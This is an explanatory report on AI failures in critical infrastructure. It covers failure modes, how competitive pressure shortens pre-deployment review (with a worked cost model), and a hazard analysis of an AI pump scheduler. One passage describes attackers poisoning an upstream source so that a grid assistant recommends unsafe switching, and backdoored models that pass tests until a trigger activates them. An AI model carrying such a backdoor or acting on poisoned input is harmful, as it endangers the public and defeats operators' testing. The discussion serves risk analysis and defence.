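# Contingency planning and pre-deployment review for AI failures in critical infrastructure

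## What is AI-integrated critical infrastructure, and how can it fail?

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Governments define it slightly differently. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities covers eleven sectors, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists wastewater, space, public administration and food among them. The public can't easily do without any of these services, and nobody can shut them down for a week to investigate a failure.

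Infrastructure is "AI-integrated" when an AI system helps run the service. The AI's role may be small, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, or large, such as shifting power between lines with nobody watching. Two safeguards apply to such systems. Pre-deployment review means checking an AI system, or a change to one, before it can affect a live service, and then deciding whether to deploy it. A contingency plan is a prepared and rehearsed set of actions for keeping the service running, or restoring it, when the AI fails, misbehaves or is unavailable.

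Much of this AI works in or near operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles office work such as email and billing. The US standards institute NIST defines OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, which includes fire controls and door locks as well as power stations. That definition appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and partner agencies, including some from five other countries. Banks and payment systems run mostly on IT, but most of the same failures can happen there.

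The operator is the organisation that runs the service and answers for it to the public, such as a water company, hospital or grid company. (The industry also calls the person at the control desk an "operator", but here that person is one of the control-room staff.) A vendor sells equipment or software to the operator, including products with AI built in, and a developer builds the underlying AI model. A water company might buy pump controllers from a vendor whose software relies on a model from a developer the water company has never dealt with. CISA notes that some OT devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so an operator can acquire AI, and come to depend on someone else's servers, through an ordinary equipment purchase.

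The guidance defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. By that definition, infrastructure has used AI for many years, since statistical forecasts and hand-written control rules qualify. The newer kinds are machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following explicit rules), large language models (LLMs, which respond to requests in ordinary language) and AI agents (software that can start actions on its own). Engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same question can get two different answers, which is a bigger problem in a control room than in a chatbot.

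The terminology is still changing. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce a NIST profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, whose planned tasks include harmonising the definitions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" for the same technologies.

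### Where the AI sits

Engineers commonly map an industrial network with the Purdue model, which stacks the equipment in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI fits in these networks, and the table below follows their placement.

| Level | What is there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors that measure the process and actuators that move it | Sensor readings supply the training data for predictive models |
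| 1: local controllers | Small computers, such as programmable logic controllers, that regulate one process | A light, pre-trained model on the controller balances load |
| 2: local supervisory systems | SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) and the screens where staff watch a process | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide systems | Systems that oversee all or part of an operation, including "historians", which store past readings | A model predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
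| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | An LLM or agent speeds up business processes, for example by drafting work orders |

On this account, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs are used in the business networks above, perhaps on data exported from the lower levels. That division is already weakening. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a US national laboratory's tool that runs a generative model on the premises to help with SCADA alarms, which is level 2 work. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 panel at which practitioners, some from California's grid operator, compared their experiences with generative and agentic AI on the grid. OATI sells this kind of software, so its page is better evidence that such projects exist than that they work well.

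The levels describe how close the AI is to the machinery but not how much authority it has. A level 1 model that only flags odd readings may be less dangerous than an office chatbot whose code an engineer pastes into a controller.

### Predicting, advising, acting and writing software

How much harm a wrong output can do depends largely on what happens to it next.

Some AI makes predictions but doesn't directly control equipment such as circuit breakers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning for forecasts. If a demand forecast is too low, planners schedule too little generation, but with a day-ahead forecast they have hours to notice the error and call up reserves.

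ERCOT also describes advisory AI, which gives control-room staff real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster. A person decides whether to act on the output, but that protects the service only if the person has the time and knowledge to disagree. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, works through a case in which this protection fails. A transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents. During a stressful period, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A staff member who is short of time and worn out by alerts accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure.

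AI that acts removes even that check. The reason Sharma and Pursiainen give for allowing it is that some load balancing happens in milliseconds, too fast for humans. They distinguish "human-on-the-loop" systems, which proceed unless someone steps in, from "human-in-the-loop" systems, which can't proceed without approval, and they want the latter for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. CISA is more cautious and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff know about them. Humans can't approve millisecond tasks in time, so protection there has to come from fixed limits around the AI, which both sources also recommend.

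AI can also write or change the software that runs a service. CISA expects vendors to offer more "intelligent devices" that can modify control, and it treats AI that updates control logic (the rules by which a controller runs its process) as needing extra human checks. Switching off an AI that forecasts or acts stops it from making new errors, but a faulty program that an AI has written for a controller keeps running after the AI is off, perhaps without any symptom until a rare condition triggers the fault. Engineers can undo the change only if they know what it was and still have the old version.

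The labels can mislead. A "forecast" that goes straight into the software that dispatches power stations, with nobody reading it, is acting.

### The kinds of failure

CISA's guidance gives a fictional example of an AI system meant to warn 30 days before an industrial generator fails.

An AI system can fail because its input data is bad. For example, if a technician fits a replacement vibration sensor that reads low, the model works exactly as designed but classifies the generator as healthy until it breaks down. This kind of failure is fairly ordinary because good sensor data is hard to collect across a spread-out system.

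Model drift is a loss of accuracy as live conditions move away from the data a model was trained on. It can happen without any equipment or software breaking. For example, if a company starts running a generator hard every evening instead of steadily all day, the generator will wear in a way the training data didn't include, and the model's warnings about it will slowly get worse. A review on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong, because the company was still running the generator steadily then.

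When faults are rare, even a model that seems accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 generators, ten of which are about to fail, and a model that catches nine of those ten but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines. It raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly five alarms in six are wrong. The rarer the fault, the larger the share of false alarms. CISA warns that such alarms cause needless shutdowns, distract staff and can lead to further human error. Missed faults become more dangerous as staff come to rely on the AI and stop checking for themselves.

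An AI system can fail to act when it should or act when it shouldn't, which Sharma and Pursiainen call errors of omission and commission. They expect problems mainly in novel conditions, where a system may freeze, fall back on brittle routines or repeat what it did last time. For example, a grid controller that learned from ordinary days might respond to a storm that has knocked out two lines at once by shifting power as usual, onto a line already at its limit. LLMs can also hallucinate, giving a plausible but false answer or reading. CISA and its partners conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

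An AI system that is always accurate can still become unavailable. If the generator's monitoring runs in the vendor's cloud, a cut cable or an outage at the developer can shut it off. The operator then needs staff who remember how to judge the generator's condition without it, and CISA lists the erosion of manual skills as a separate risk. Several operators may also lose the same service together. Thapa and colleagues use "AI supply chain" for everything an AI system needs, from training data to cloud providers and update channels, and warn that problems in this supply chain can create common-mode risk. In a common-mode failure, systems that seemed independent fail at the same time because they share a component or supplier. For example, a hospital's plan may assume that the telephones work, and the telephone company's plan may assume that the power does. If the hospital, the telephone company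 and the power company all rely on one model, both assumptions can fail in the same hour.

AI systems can also fail because someone has tampered with them. In Thapa and colleagues' case of the unsafe switching advice, an attacker had corrupted a source upstream of the assistant, such as a document it consulted or an update to its model. From the control desk, this looks much like an ordinary error, but it differs in two ways that matter for reviews and plans. Attackers can implant a backdoor that leaves a model behaving normally until a trigger activates it, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, so the model may pass its tests. The backup copy may also carry the same corruption.

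### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Whether one of these faults stays small depends on the system around it. The usual terms for describing this come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began work on the subject after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains two of them, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that staff can't immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly changes the rest.

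Tight coupling is mainly a matter of time. *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US health-care quality agency AHRQ, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain period once they have begun. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so a fault leaves operators almost no time to think. A water network with a day's supply in its tanks is more loosely coupled, because the stored water gives operators more time to respond.

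Perrow claims that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from the way the system is built, though they may still be rare. At Lake Peigneur, for example, a lake, an oil rig and a mine turned out to be parts of a single system. The lake drained in seven hours. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Normal Accidents*, the people running each part understood none of the connections.

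Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra precautions don't necessarily help, because they add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Operators often install AI as such a precaution, to spot faults early. CISA lists both of Perrow's properties among the effects of AI in OT: more complexity, and a greater risk of cascading failure from tighter coupling. For example, where a planner used to read a forecast and telephone a power station, software now passes the forecast straight on. This is faster, but it removes a delay in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. Thapa and colleagues add that shared models and data can carry a failure between systems that have no physical connection, along routes that a map of pipes and cables won't show.

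Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy (backup parts and extra safety devices) as the only engineering remedy. They argue that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Other researchers had cited air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system that stays safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers decoupled it by splitting the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time.

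That seems right, but it is less reassuring for AI, because loosening the coupling means putting slack back in, and operators often buy AI to take slack out. The theory also gives no accident rate, so a water company can't use it to estimate how often to expect trouble. But it is a good reason to doubt that testing alone will ever find every problem.

### What review and contingency planning each do

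NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and CISA applies that definition to AI in OT. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability of failure × harm if it fails

Review works mainly on the first term and contingency planning on the second. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-five chance of failing in a given year, and a failure would cut the service for 20 hours. The expected loss is 4 hours a year. A review that halves the chance of failure brings it down to 2 hours. A plan that restores service within 5 hours brings it down to 1 hour without any review, and the two together bring it to half an hour. (The numbers are again only for illustration, and an average is a crude measure: 20 hours without power in one stretch is far worse for a hospital than 20 separate hours.)

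A contingency plan has an advantage over a review because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the cause of a failure. Dulac and colleagues compare this to lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. CISA and its partners say that "incidents are inevitable" and tell operators to include AI failures in their response procedures.

A contingency plan only helps if there is time to carry it out. If an AI controller adds too much of a treatment chemical to a water supply and the water reaches homes before anyone notices, switching to manual control stops further harm but doesn't help the people who have already drunk it. The less time there is between a wrong output and its physical effect, the more the service depends on which problems reviewers found before deployment and whether they allowed the AI to act alone.

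## How does competition shorten review before deployment?

A longer review usually delays the launch, and the operator gives up whatever the AI would have earned or saved in the meantime. If its rivals already use AI, it may also lose customers to them. The pressure to shorten review grows as more operators adopt AI.

### How fast AI is arriving

Telephone companies rate how automated their networks are on a scale from level 0, where staff run the network by hand, to level 5, where the network runs itself. The scale comes from TM Forum, an industry association. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* covers a March 2026 TM Forum report based on a survey of 125 people at 80 companies. Of these people, 21% put their company at level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier, and about 32% of companies had introduced generative AI into network operations. A two-point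 rise means little in a sample that small, and TM Forum considers its own assessment tool too subjective. The consultancy Accenture found 79% of companies still at level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's view that most are between levels 2 and 3. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia State of AI in Telecommunications* reports that about 88% of companies in an Nvidia survey placed themselves at levels 1 to 3, which is consistent with either account.

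In energy, the answer depends heavily on who is counting. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 34% of electricity and utility companies in the EU used some kind of AI in 2025, against 20% of companies overall. Deloitte got much higher numbers in April 2026 from executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All 60 were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% agents, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. Part of the gap is that Deloitte counted pilots, and part is probably company size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for all US firms but 37% for those with at least 250 employees. (The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so its older figures aren't comparable.)

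S&P Global (2026) asked staff at utilities and oil and gas companies how much the AI is allowed to do, which the percentages above don't show. They said about a quarter of the AI projects funded in the past year aimed for full autonomy, meaning the AI would act without human intervention. Of those surveyed, 27% said their organisation had fully integrated agents, compared with 18% across all industries.

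Medical devices are easier to count, because companies need authorisation to sell them. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices, up from 1,451 last year. According to IntuitionLabs, the 1,451 figure runs to the end of 2025, and the newest decision on the current list dates from 29 June 2026. That suggests roughly 160 authorisations in half a year. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 253 in all of 2024. The FDA warns that its list isn't comprehensive, and it may have added some older devices late. As of September 2026, it had authorised no device that uses generative AI or an LLM.

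Nobody seems to have a comparable count for industrial control systems. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of Dragos, which sells security for such systems, writes in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that early adopters are putting AI controllers directly into operations, and that there are some early attempts to let agents make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. Surveys in this area can also make adoption look more advanced than it is. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for operational technology (OT) security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function.

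### A model of how long to review

Suppose an operator has an AI system ready to switch on and can review it for t months first. Each month of review costs the operator g in lost gain. The chance of a serious failure after launch starts at p0 and falls as p0·e^(-kt), where k measures how quickly reviewers find and fix problems. A failure costs the operator L. The expected total cost is then:

cost = g·t + p0·e^(-kt)·L

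The operator should keep reviewing for as long as another month removes more expected loss than it costs. At time t, review is reducing the expected loss by k·p0·e^(-kt)·L a month. The best time to stop is when that has dropped to g, which gives:

t = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/g)

If the result is negative, the operator does best with no review at all.

The numbers in this table are invented. In every row p0 is 10% and k is 0.5 per month, so reviewers halve the remaining risk about every 1.4 months.

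| Case | L | g per month | Best review time | Chance of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator counts only its own loss | $40m | $1m | 1.4 months | 5% |
| The public's whole loss counts | $400m | $1m | 6 months | 0.5% |
| Operator counts only its own loss, and a rival's head start doubles the cost of waiting | $40m | $2m | 0 | 10% |

When it has a rival, the operator launches immediately and leaves the public with an expected loss of $40m (a 10% chance of a $400m loss). Six months of review would have reduced that expected loss to $2m, but the delay would have cost $6m.

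The operator loses $2m a month by waiting, but only half of that is a loss to society. The first $1m is what the AI adds, such as lower running costs, and everyone is worse off for getting it late. The second $1m is business that would go to the rival, so the rival gains what the operator loses. If both companies skip their reviews, neither gets a head start. They end up with about as many customers as if both had waited, but each now runs a system with a 10% chance of failing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among AI developers, who all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same.

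In this example, though, ignoring most of the public's loss shortens the review more than rivalry does. Because of the logarithm, doubling g takes 1.4 months off the review whatever L is, unless the review has already reached zero. Counting only a tenth of the public's loss takes off 4.6 months. So an operator that had to bear the whole $400m would still review for about 4.6 months with a rival ahead of it. Different numbers would give a different split, but people can easily blame competition for a short review that the operator would have done anyway.

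*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) summarises a software release policy by Goel and Okumoto, who weigh the cost of testing against the higher cost of fixing faults once the software is in use. A company can count the cost of a late release as part of the cost of testing. If testing or delay is expensive enough, the best policy is to do no testing.

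The model leaves out testing after launch. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that a company that keeps testing after release can sensibly release earlier, and may have fewer failures over the product's life even though it launches with more bugs. This is a reasonable defence of early release for software whose early failures are minor and reversible, but a poor one for a controller that adds chemicals to drinking water.

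### What the race models add

Economists have modelled patent races since at least 1979, and researchers have since adapted the idea to AI. The best-known version is by Armstrong and colleagues (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is how likely it is to avoid a disaster. More safety slows a team down, so a team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

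In the review-time model, the rival's only effect is to increase g. The race models explain the increase, since what each team loses by waiting depends on what the others do. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignore them and risk a setback. The more often it ignores them, the more likely a setback becomes.

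*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to separating the public and private parts of g. It divides the effect of racing into parts due to discounting (valuing early gains more than late ones), the harm that a developer's risks impose on others, and the contest itself. In the example above, the harm to others corresponds roughly to the missing $360m of loss, and the contest to the second $1m a month.

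There is some evidence that competition can lead people to develop AI less safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Risk preferences alone did not explain the results. But the game was idealised, and participants were not accountable for real harm, such as a hospital losing power.

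These models also fit infrastructure less well than they fit AI developers. Many of them assume one big prize for finishing first, whereas a telephone company that launches six months late loses some customers and stays in business. They also often assume that a disaster harms every competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses that assumption to challenge the common intuition that a large enough catastrophe would deter early deployment. If a rival's accident would ruin a company anyway, the company's own caution protects it less. But a telephone network failure mostly harms the company that runs the network and its customers, so that company's caution does protect it. Both differences suggest that operators feel less pressure to race than developers do.

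*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to slow down. In the model, a firm whose progress stays hidden until it deploys can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Two telephone companies that agreed to test for six months may have the same problem, because neither can easily see when the other stops testing.

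### How pressure reaches operators without rivals

Most households can't choose their water company, and many can't choose who runs their power lines. For these operators, the part of g that comes from rivals should be zero, though competition can still affect them indirectly.

Even a utility with no competitors buys from vendors that compete with each other. In S&P Global's survey, respondents' most common source of AI over the previous year was their own developers (49%), but 46% had received it as an upgrade or add-on to an application they already had, and 45% had received it embedded in hardware. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, sorts grid software by whether AI is absent, planned, connected from outside or built into the core functions. It covers SCADA and the systems that manage outages and local distribution.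 INL warns that the data come from vendors' public claims, which it hasn't tested.

When AI comes in an update, the vendor has in effect chosen t. Its g includes sales it might lose to other vendors, and its L is only the part of the damage that it has to pay for. That part may be small. In an S&P Global survey, 36% of energy respondents said their own technical team is held responsible when an autonomous system misbehaves, and 26% said the vendor is. The operator can still do its own review, but only if somebody notices that an ordinary update contains AI.

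Cost and staffing targets don't depend on rivals either. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (AN stands for autonomous networks) lists reducing the cost of operations and maintenance among the top reasons for automating. China Mobile reports that it needs over 30% less back-end labour for this work in its network operations centres. These savings are real gains, so society should count them in g. But if a company saves money by letting go of the people who could run the network by hand, any failure will also last longer and cost more. A manager with a savings target for this year may count only the savings.

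Lee writes that chief executives, boards and investors are also pushing operators to adopt AI, which puts pressure on "testing and validation timelines". He thinks operators would adopt the same products much more slowly if they weren't called AI. His account is about as direct as any in the published testimony, but he gives no figures. Even a local monopoly can come to feel that it is in a race. KPMG (2026) tells utilities to "move fast" and compete aggressively before their largest customers leave the grid for good. *Utilities in the AI era* reports that 88% of utility executives surveyed by IBM, which sells AI to utilities, expected AI to bring a measurable competitive advantage.

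Governments also encourage adoption, although there is little evidence that this shortens reviews. For example, INL has developed a framework called Cognito that helps utilities assess whether they are ready for AI and find uses for it. This puts at most mild pressure on utilities to adopt AI, and an honest readiness assessment could just as well slow a project down.

Staff can also start using AI without telling anyone. Thapa and colleagues define "shadow AI" as unapproved or undocumented use that has had no formal risk assessment, security review, logging or oversight. In infrastructure, they say, it may include using public chatbots to troubleshoot equipment, write code, analyse incidents or support operational decisions. An engineer who pastes an alarm log into a chatbot is probably trying to save time rather than responding to competition. But nobody has reviewed the tool, and contingency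 planners can't account for it if they don't know it is in use.

It's hard to say how common shadow AI is. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports US Census data from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 22.6% of firms said their employees used AI for work and 17.9% said the business itself did. Shadow AI might contribute to the gap, but some or all of it could arise because the question about employees covered six months and the question about the business covered two weeks. The figures also cover every industry, and the firms that reported employee use evidently knew about it.

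### Reasons to doubt that rivalry is the cause

Competition can also make an operator more careful. When TM Forum asked telephone companies about their customer-related reasons for automating, 86% rated improving customer experience as very important, and 80% said the same of service assurance (keeping the service up to its promised quality). A company whose customers leave after an outage has a larger L. Suppose the rival in the invented example doubles g to $2m, but a failure would also drive away another $40m of business. L rises to $80m, and the best review time goes back to 1.4 months. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar effect, in which a team that ignored safety is exposed with some probability and then earns nothing.

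This protection works only where customers can switch providers and can tell which provider was careless. So it is strongest for telephone companies, where rivalry also raises g the most, and it barely exists for water utilities.

Delay can also cost the public more than it costs the operator. TM Forum blames most network outages on mistakes staff make during changes, and hopes automation will prevent many of these outages. If the AI system in the example would save the public another $3m a month by preventing outages, the best review time for society falls from six months to about 3.2 months.

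Many utilities don't seem to be rushing to deploy AI. In a mid-2025 National Grid Partners survey reported by Enlit, 96% of respondents called AI a strategic priority, but only 4% said their company had a mature, well-funded programme. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that grid operators are adopting AI for forecasting and planning, but make little use of it for autonomous real-time control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. In T&D World's *AI at the Grid Edge*, 45% of executives named unproven technology managing critical systems as a barrier to adoption. S&P Global's figures suggest more haste, but they also include oil and gas companies, and a project that aims at autonomy may never achieve it. In the past year, energy companies terminated about a third of their AI projects, including 9% of all projects after deployment. This could mean that companies were reviewing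 the projects, although S&P Global suggests that poor data was part of the reason.

Operators who hurry may not know the risk. Anna Corsaro, in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, lists competitive pressure among the causes of fast adoption, but she also argues that AI often goes into service before staff understand how it works, because of relentless operational demands rather than negligence. Her article is an opinion piece without data, but the argument is plausible. Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey*, on the same National Grid Partners survey, lists a skills shortage as a main obstacle to deployment. Staff who lack the skills to deploy AI may also be unable to judge it.

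In the model, underestimating p0 can shorten review as much as competition does. Suppose the operator with no rival, a g of $1m and an L of $40m believes p0 is 5% when it is actually 10%. Its best review time based on that belief is zero, the same as when a rival doubled g. A short review alone therefore doesn't show whether the operator faced a rival or underestimated p0.

### What evidence would tell them apart

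*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that researchers have to establish the effects of competition in each setting rather than assume them. The adoption surveys can't establish them for infrastructure because they count AI systems without measuring how many weeks of testing each one received. Researchers would need records of when each review began and ended, what it found and who approved the launch.

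With such records, they could compare operators with and without rivals that installed the same product. If rivalry is the cause, reviews should be shorter where customers can switch, and should get shorter after a competitor announces a launch. If the pressure comes through vendors, reviews should also get shorter at monopolies around the dates of product releases. Short reviews at monopolies with no new release and no savings target would suggest that operators don't know the risks or don't bear much of the loss.

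The risk estimates that staff wrote down before launch would help even more. An operator that recorded a 10% chance of failure and launched anyway knew the risk it was taking, but one that recorded 5%, or nothing, may not have. Researchers could also give some operators good data on how often similar systems have failed and see whether they test for longer. Operators that had underestimated the risk probably would, while those that already knew it and were hurrying because of a rival would probably change little.

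## What should a review before deployment check?

Suppose a water company wants to let AI decide when its pumps run. The pumps lift treated water into two hilltop tanks, and gravity carries it down to the town. Currently, the pumps simply start when a tank falls to one level and stop when it rises to another. A vendor offers a machine-learning model that would set a new schedule every hour from demand forecasts and electricity prices, so that the pumps run mostly when power is cheap. A sound review of this system takes eight steps, and the first comes before the company buys anything.

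### Does the company need AI?

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before trying a newer, more complex one. The guidance's fictional generator assessment also sets targets in advance, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so the operator can later tell whether the AI was worth having.

The established technology for pumps is quite good. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) simulated pump schedules for Randers, a Danish town of about 64,000 people. Their method uses no machine learning. It plans 24 hours ahead with a simple model of the tanks, replans every hour, and is designed to keep the tanks at least half full for emergencies. Over 100 simulated days, a version that ignored errors in its model cost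 €387.2 a day in electricity but broke the limits on tank levels 391 times. A "robust" version, which allowed for any error up to a set size, cost €421.0 a day and never broke them. The difference is about €34 a day, or roughly €12,000 a year.

Ürkmez and colleagues ran these simulations on the same simplified model that the method plans with, so the method might do worse on real pipes. The water company should still compare the vendor's AI with a method like this, as well as with its current rule. If the AI would save only a few thousand euros a year more than such a method, a proper review could easily cost more than the extra savings.

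### What does it touch?

If the company goes ahead, it needs an inventory of the AI components and everything that relies on them, which CISA tells operators to make. The pump model reads tank levels, flows, a demand forecast and electricity prices, and it sends schedules to the pump controllers. The maintenance planner may use those schedules to decide when to take a pump apart, and the fire brigade relies on the water in the tanks. A simple question about each input can reveal a serious problem. For example, if the price feed stops, does the model treat the missing price as zero and run the pumps all day?

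The vendor holds much of this information, so the company should ask for it before signing a contract. CISA recommends demanding explicit details of the AI features, a list of the software's components (a software bill of materials), and where the models run. The vendor should also have to tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Otherwise this company might never learn that the same model had nearly emptied another town's tanks. CISA also suggests asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, restricting what the vendor does with operational data, and letting the operator switch AI features off.

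To make testing possible, the company should add contract terms that give it notice of each update, the right to delay the update or keep the previous version, and the vendor's own test results, including failures.

Even then, the company probably won't get to see inside the model, and the vendor may not be able to either if it bought the model from a developer. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI-security researchers often assume transparent models and offline tests, while operators have black-box models, old equipment and short windows for testing. The company can still test a black-box model by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. But it can't learn why the model chose a schedule this way, so it has less reason to trust the model in conditions it hasn't tested.

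A small water company also has little bargaining power, and CISA's guidance is voluntary. If the vendor refuses these terms, the company can buy something else or give the AI less authority.

### What may it do?

Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system with deliberately restricted authority, connections and capacity for damage. In the pump case, the AI might be allowed only to propose start and stop times for two pumps, with no access to the valves or the chemical dosing. The local pump controller would reject any schedule that left a tank less than half full, and control-room staff would have to approve any schedule that kept both pumps off for more than six hours. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to that network.

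Something other than the AI has to enforce these limits, preferably using different sensors. If a level sensor sticks at "full", an AI and a safety limit that both rely on it will let the tank run dry. A separate float switch in the tank is a cheap way to avoid this.

Fixed limits protect best against dangers that somebody has thought of. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, make this point about "shields", software wrappers that override an AI's unsafe actions but are less effective against behaviour their designers didn't anticipate. The company therefore needs to search for dangers systematically, and it should expect to revise the limits afterwards.

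### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a structured search, done before anyone uses a system, for ways the system can cause harm. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), looks for ways that control over the system might be inadequate, whether or not anything breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. For example, the pump AI refills the tanks at night because power is cheap, while the maintenance crew isolates the pumps at night because demand is low. Both are following their instructions, but the tanks are nearly empty by morning.

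STPA has four steps. The first is to name the losses that the company wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A stuck sensor doesn't count, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas suggest having no more than about seven to ten hazards, and three will do for the pumps:

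- H1: The tanks hold less than half their capacity. This does no harm on an ordinary day, but the town could run out of water in a large fire or a long power cut.
- H2: Pressure in the mains is outside its safe range. High pressure can burst pipes, and low pressure can let dirty water in through leaks.
- H3: Treated water stands in the tanks for so long that its disinfectant fades.

Reviewers can restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the tanks must hold at least half their capacity". These constraints can conflict. For example, a company that keeps its tanks very full to avoid H1 makes H3 more likely.

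The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides, includes operations management in its example, along with staff and automatic controllers. For the pumps, managers set a cost target, control-room staff supervise the AI, and the AI sends schedules to the pump controllers, which run the pumps. The feedback is tank levels, flows and pressures. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. For example, staff might be able to override a schedule but have no screen showing how full it will leave the tanks by morning.

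In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Analysts who check the AI's command to run the pumps against these four will find at least five unsafe control actions.

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
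|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI doesn't order pumping while a burst main is draining a tank | H1 |
| Given | The AI starts both pumps while a crew has the valve to a tank closed | H2 |
| Given | The AI orders small top-ups for weeks, so most of the stored water never moves | H3 |
| Too late | The AI waits for cheaper power and starts refilling after the morning peak has begun | H1, H2 |
| Stopped too soon | The AI stops pumping when the price rises, before the tanks hold enough for the day | H1 |

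Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context usually determines whether the command is dangerous. Starting both pumps, for example, is normal on a hot afternoon and dangerous only when the valve is closed. Leveson and Thomas also want analysts to list an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. They describe the four types of error as provably complete, which means that no fifth type exists, but an analyst can still overlook a specific context such as the closed valve.

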